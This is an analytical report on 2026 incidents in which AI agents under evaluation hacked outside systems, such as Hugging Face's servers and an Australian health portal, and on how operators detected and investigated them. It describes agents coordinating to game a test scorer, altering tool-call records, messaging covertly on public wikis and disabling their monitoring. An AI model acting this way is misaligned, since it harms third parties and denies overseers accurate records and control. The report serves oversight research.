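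Better recording would not have changed what happened on 27 June. The security tool worked, and the responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and noticed the message board. They then let the run continue, possibly because suspicious network activity seems less alarming when it comes from a hacking test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test were inside another company's servers.

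Knowledge of the problem also failed to reach the people who needed it. A team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders of incident response did not appreciate the problem when they dealt with the outage in July. The repairs they ordered were a real attempt at prevention, but agents reached the public internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

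### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. According to its timeline, as summarised by Dubach, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, just under eight days after its agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers and six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. Activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert, and OpenAI says this activity was not part of the events that led to the breach. The company's monitoring therefore never detected the break-in at Hugging Face itself. The alert did lead OpenAI to stop the continuing activity on its own systems, although the agents gained control of more of those systems in the hours between the alert and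 the response.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had traced to the agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) also describes OpenAI learning of its responsibility through this request.

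Reuters had reported that OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), OpenAI said the Reuters account contained inaccuracies but did not respond when asked what they were. The dates in OpenAI's own report support the order of events Reuters gave.

Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did but not that it was a group of AI agents taking a test. OpenAI had the agents' action records but had not searched them for an attack on Hugging Face. Comparing an agent's log with a mail gateway's log addresses the same problem, but here nobody had arranged the comparison in advance.

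The two timelines also differ in places. Hugging Face dates the first command that agents ran with full administrator rights on an outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed access of that kind to 11:34. The companies may mean different machines or apply different standards of proof. If they mean the same machine, OpenAI's timeline places this access more than seven hours later than Hugging Face's does.

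### What the two investigations covered

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a separate analysis on the same day as OpenAI. Fortune (2026) gives its length as 91 pages, compared with OpenAI's 37. Two people from METR and one from Redwood had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) complements OpenAI's report more than it checks it:

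| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Lists warnings from May onwards | Outside the agreed scope |
| Delay | Dates its first alert after the breach to 19 July | Covers events only up to 13 July |
| Scale | Counts servers, credentials and repositories | Counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Motive | The agents were looking for solutions to the test | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked |
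| Altered records | No observed tampering affected the logs that graders and monitors read | About 7 per cent of the action records contained altered tool calls |

OpenAI had excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs from the outside review. The agreed review period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records METR examined were from 7 July or later. Nobody outside the company has therefore confirmed its account of the missed warnings. That account is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own mistakes, but OpenAI may have left out other warnings.

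The same caution applies to OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved its ability to recognise this behaviour after studying the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar failure. A page would also have helped only if someone had stopped the runs, which the staff on call did not do on 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, and their number will depend on the false-alarm rate.

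The best fix depends on which account of the agents' motive is right. If they wanted the answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better, but if they wanted to understand the scorer, changing how the test judges success would do more good. METR based its view on the agents' reasoning and messages, many of which discussed how to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer.

Both investigations point to impossible tasks as a cause, and one that OpenAI could fix. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning of agents in training and found that they had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The stored records already contained evidence of this trend, and charting it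 might have given an early warning.

### Gaps in a very large record

METR received about 1,300 action records with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Few outside investigators have had so much material, but it was still incomplete.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by whether the agent had mentioned the message board. METR says it substantially revised its account after each return visit. For example, the investigators had thought one recurring word meant a phase of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If they had left after the first two days, as OpenAI originally planned, they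 would have published a less accurate account and had no way of knowing that it was less accurate.

They tested how complete the larger set was by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the records captured a bit more than 90 per cent of that activity. This check is close to the coverage measure that Nian and colleagues propose, applied to a real incident. Some entries were missing because resets of the agents' test machines had wiped recent history, and some records appeared to end early.

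The records also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. The estimates were accurate enough to show hundreds of agents joining the attack over several hours, but they might not show which of two agents acted first.

Agents had altered tool calls in at least 96 records, so the records misstated what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials. The agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the test's automatic scorer, and METR found no case where their stated aim was to deceive people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes, or that agents edited the message board after gaining more access on 19 July.

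OpenAI stated that no tampering affected the logs its graders and monitors read, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both can be true if those logs and the records METR received are separate copies. An auditor in a similar case should ask which copy is the original and where it was stored.

The agents' reasoning was more reliable than their tool calls. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning and showed little interest in altering it, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Operators can't count on the next model making the same assumption.

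No one could have read all of these records. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each record and 65 working years for the whole set.

The investigators therefore relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies but was not confident it would have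 detected them.

This falls short of Nadella's principle that no model should verify its own work. A model from another company would have been more independent, though it might have made some of the same errors. Because METR disclosed these problems, readers can give more weight to the counts it checked than to the anecdotes it could not verify.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR states that it has disclosed any removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admits that some drafting decisions were made partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its findings, but the admission shows that dependence on access can affect even an unpaid reviewer.

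### What OpenAI found in its old logs

While investigating the breach, OpenAI found signs of other incidents. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, Reuters, 25 September 2026) cites one person's estimate that the company had found roughly two dozen by mid-September. The number was still rising as teams read through internal logs. OpenAI said the review would take months and that it had notified dozens of outside parties. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, the company told Reuters it had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face incident.

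Detecting and disclosing a failure can take months. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI agents broke into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered the break-in about two months later, in August, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a general inbox. Albanese said he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this way of disclosing it was unacceptable.

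In another case, people inside OpenAI apparently knew what its agents were doing but said nothing publicly. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while working on a web research test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, names the four researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the activity on a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A few days later, Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported that six sets of investigators had found more than ten other sites the agents had used.

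OpenAI's staff could establish what had happened on the wiki, so the activity was observable to the company in the ordinary sense. But the wiki's owners and the public learned of it from other people. Seetharaman and colleagues also report a claim that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, some of the later delay came from a decision about what to look for rather than difficulty finding it.

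On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This low threshold is sensible because a company often can't judge an incident's importance until outsiders add what they know, but it doesn't ensure that a disclosure contains what the affected people need. When OpenAI announced on 25 September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, it declined to say when the agents had posted them or whether the images showed real people.

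OpenAI had the images because it uses some users' data in training, after removing names and other identifying details. Removing those details protects users, but it may make it harder to find and warn the people whose images leaked. Someone in Daniel Reed's position could read the announcement and not know whether it concerned them.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led other developers to look through their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A random check of 1 per cent of the runs would have missed all six about 94 per cent of the time.

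The earliest incident dated from April. According to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*, Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and sent notifications to the three affected organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them. Two of the three had not detected anything. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. In another incident, an internal research model stopped once it had reached the same conclusion, a difference that a log of network traffic alone could not have shown.

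The evidence had therefore been in the records for up to three months before anyone searched for it. Anthropic then found it within six days of OpenAI's announcement. Insurance Journal quotes the company admitting that watching the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Seetharaman and colleagues report that the incident prompted Google and Meta to search for similar behaviour by their own agents, and that both also found it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta and British government researchers were among those that had made disclosures by 10 August. The researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, which documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol during its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Institute reported the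 actions on 4 August, at most about five weeks after they took place in July.

These reviews are the best evidence so far for Nadella's seventh principle, that the industry should learn from each failure, because the other companies used one company's disclosure to decide what to search for. The reviews also suggest that the number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked, so a company that reports none may not have searched.

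### Traces on the public internet

These companies all searched their own records, whereas Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, has looked for agents from the outside, using traces they leave on public websites. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five reports published between 23 September and 14 October 2026, three of them on a blog for volunteers. Much of the evidence comes from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses and publishes the results.

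Some of the findings concerned previously undisclosed activity. Transluce reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website of the US Department of Education. It also reported that OpenAI agents had bypassed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's controls against automated visitors, in an incident separate from the one Albanese described. On the day the findings about US agencies appeared, OpenAI said its models had accessed information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau, but that it had found no evidence of unauthorised access there.

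Public traces cannot replace an operator's records. They show only requests that reached a site which publishes them, without the agent's instructions or full reasoning. In two of the five reports, Transluce could not identify the model or the operator. In a third, it identified several companies' models that had tried to get past restrictions during benchmark runs, but it did not establish that any had succeeded. No one can calculate a failure rate from these traces, because nobody knows how many agents behaved properly on the same sites.

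Their advantage is that the operator does not choose what investigators see. Outsiders can use them to check a company's list of incidents. If the operator is unknown, though, investigators have nobody to question or hold accountable. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues discussed in 2024 would help most in these cases, but only if agents kept their identifiers while breaking other rules.

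### Which kinds of protection the cases support

The strongest evidence is for using records to reconstruct events afterwards. OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic all used stored records to establish what agents had done, in some cases months later. The work was labor-intensive, and Seetharaman and colleagues report that roughly 100 people took some part in OpenAI's effort to understand the Hugging Face attack. The reconstructions also left gaps, but without records, the companies could not have answered most of the same questions.

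The evidence that these measures catch failures quickly is mixed. OpenAI's coding monitor found problems within half an hour of a run ending and led to at least one repair. The newsletter thezvi describes another possible success, in which OpenAI paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards. In the Hugging Face incident, alerts came early enough, but people did not act on them in time. Hugging Face reacted within about two days, without access to the agents' records or reasoning. When an agent attacks someone else's systems, the target's ordinary security logs may be as important as anything the agent's operator collects.

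These cases offer the least support for prevention. The barriers around the test environments blocked some attempts, but agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic still reached outside systems. OpenAI has since found that its normal product instructions and harness can make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. It also found that the automatic review it offers customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. These experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that the July incident provides little evidence about the safeguards OpenAI had deliberately left out. Prevention is also harder to observe from the outside, because blocked actions are seldom reported in the news.

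In June, METR found that no listed agent had effectively disabled a monitor, but this may not hold for later models. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents weakening its monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who noticed first | Evidence | Delay | What the record showed or lacked |
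|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding agents, up to March 2026 | OpenAI's monitor model or its employees | Full action records, including reasoning | Up to 30 minutes after a run, for the monitor | Showed attempts to get round restrictions, but not how many the monitor missed |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Activity on its own systems | About two days; OpenAI made the connection after nine | Showed most actions and reasoning; lacked some entries and exact times, and contained altered tool calls |
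| Australian health portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | Probably its review of old logs | About two months, then up to six weeks to tell the government | Apparently held the evidence before anyone looked for it |
| Messages on public wikis, 2026 | Probably OpenAI employees, though outsiders reported it first | Messages on public pages | Staff knew for weeks before the public did | Showed what the agents wrote to each other |
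| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in at least two of three incidents | 141,006 stored runs | Up to about three months | Showed which models knew their targets were real |
| Google's and Meta's agents | The companies themselves | Searches prompted by the July incident | Unclear | Showed behaviour similar to that of OpenAI's agents |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | The Institute | Its own tests | About five weeks at most | Showed 19 unsanctioned actions |
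| Transluce's investigations, September and October 2026 | Transluce and volunteers, for activity not already known to the operator | Traces on public websites | Often unclear | Showed requests to websites; lacked full reasoning and sometimes the operator's identity |
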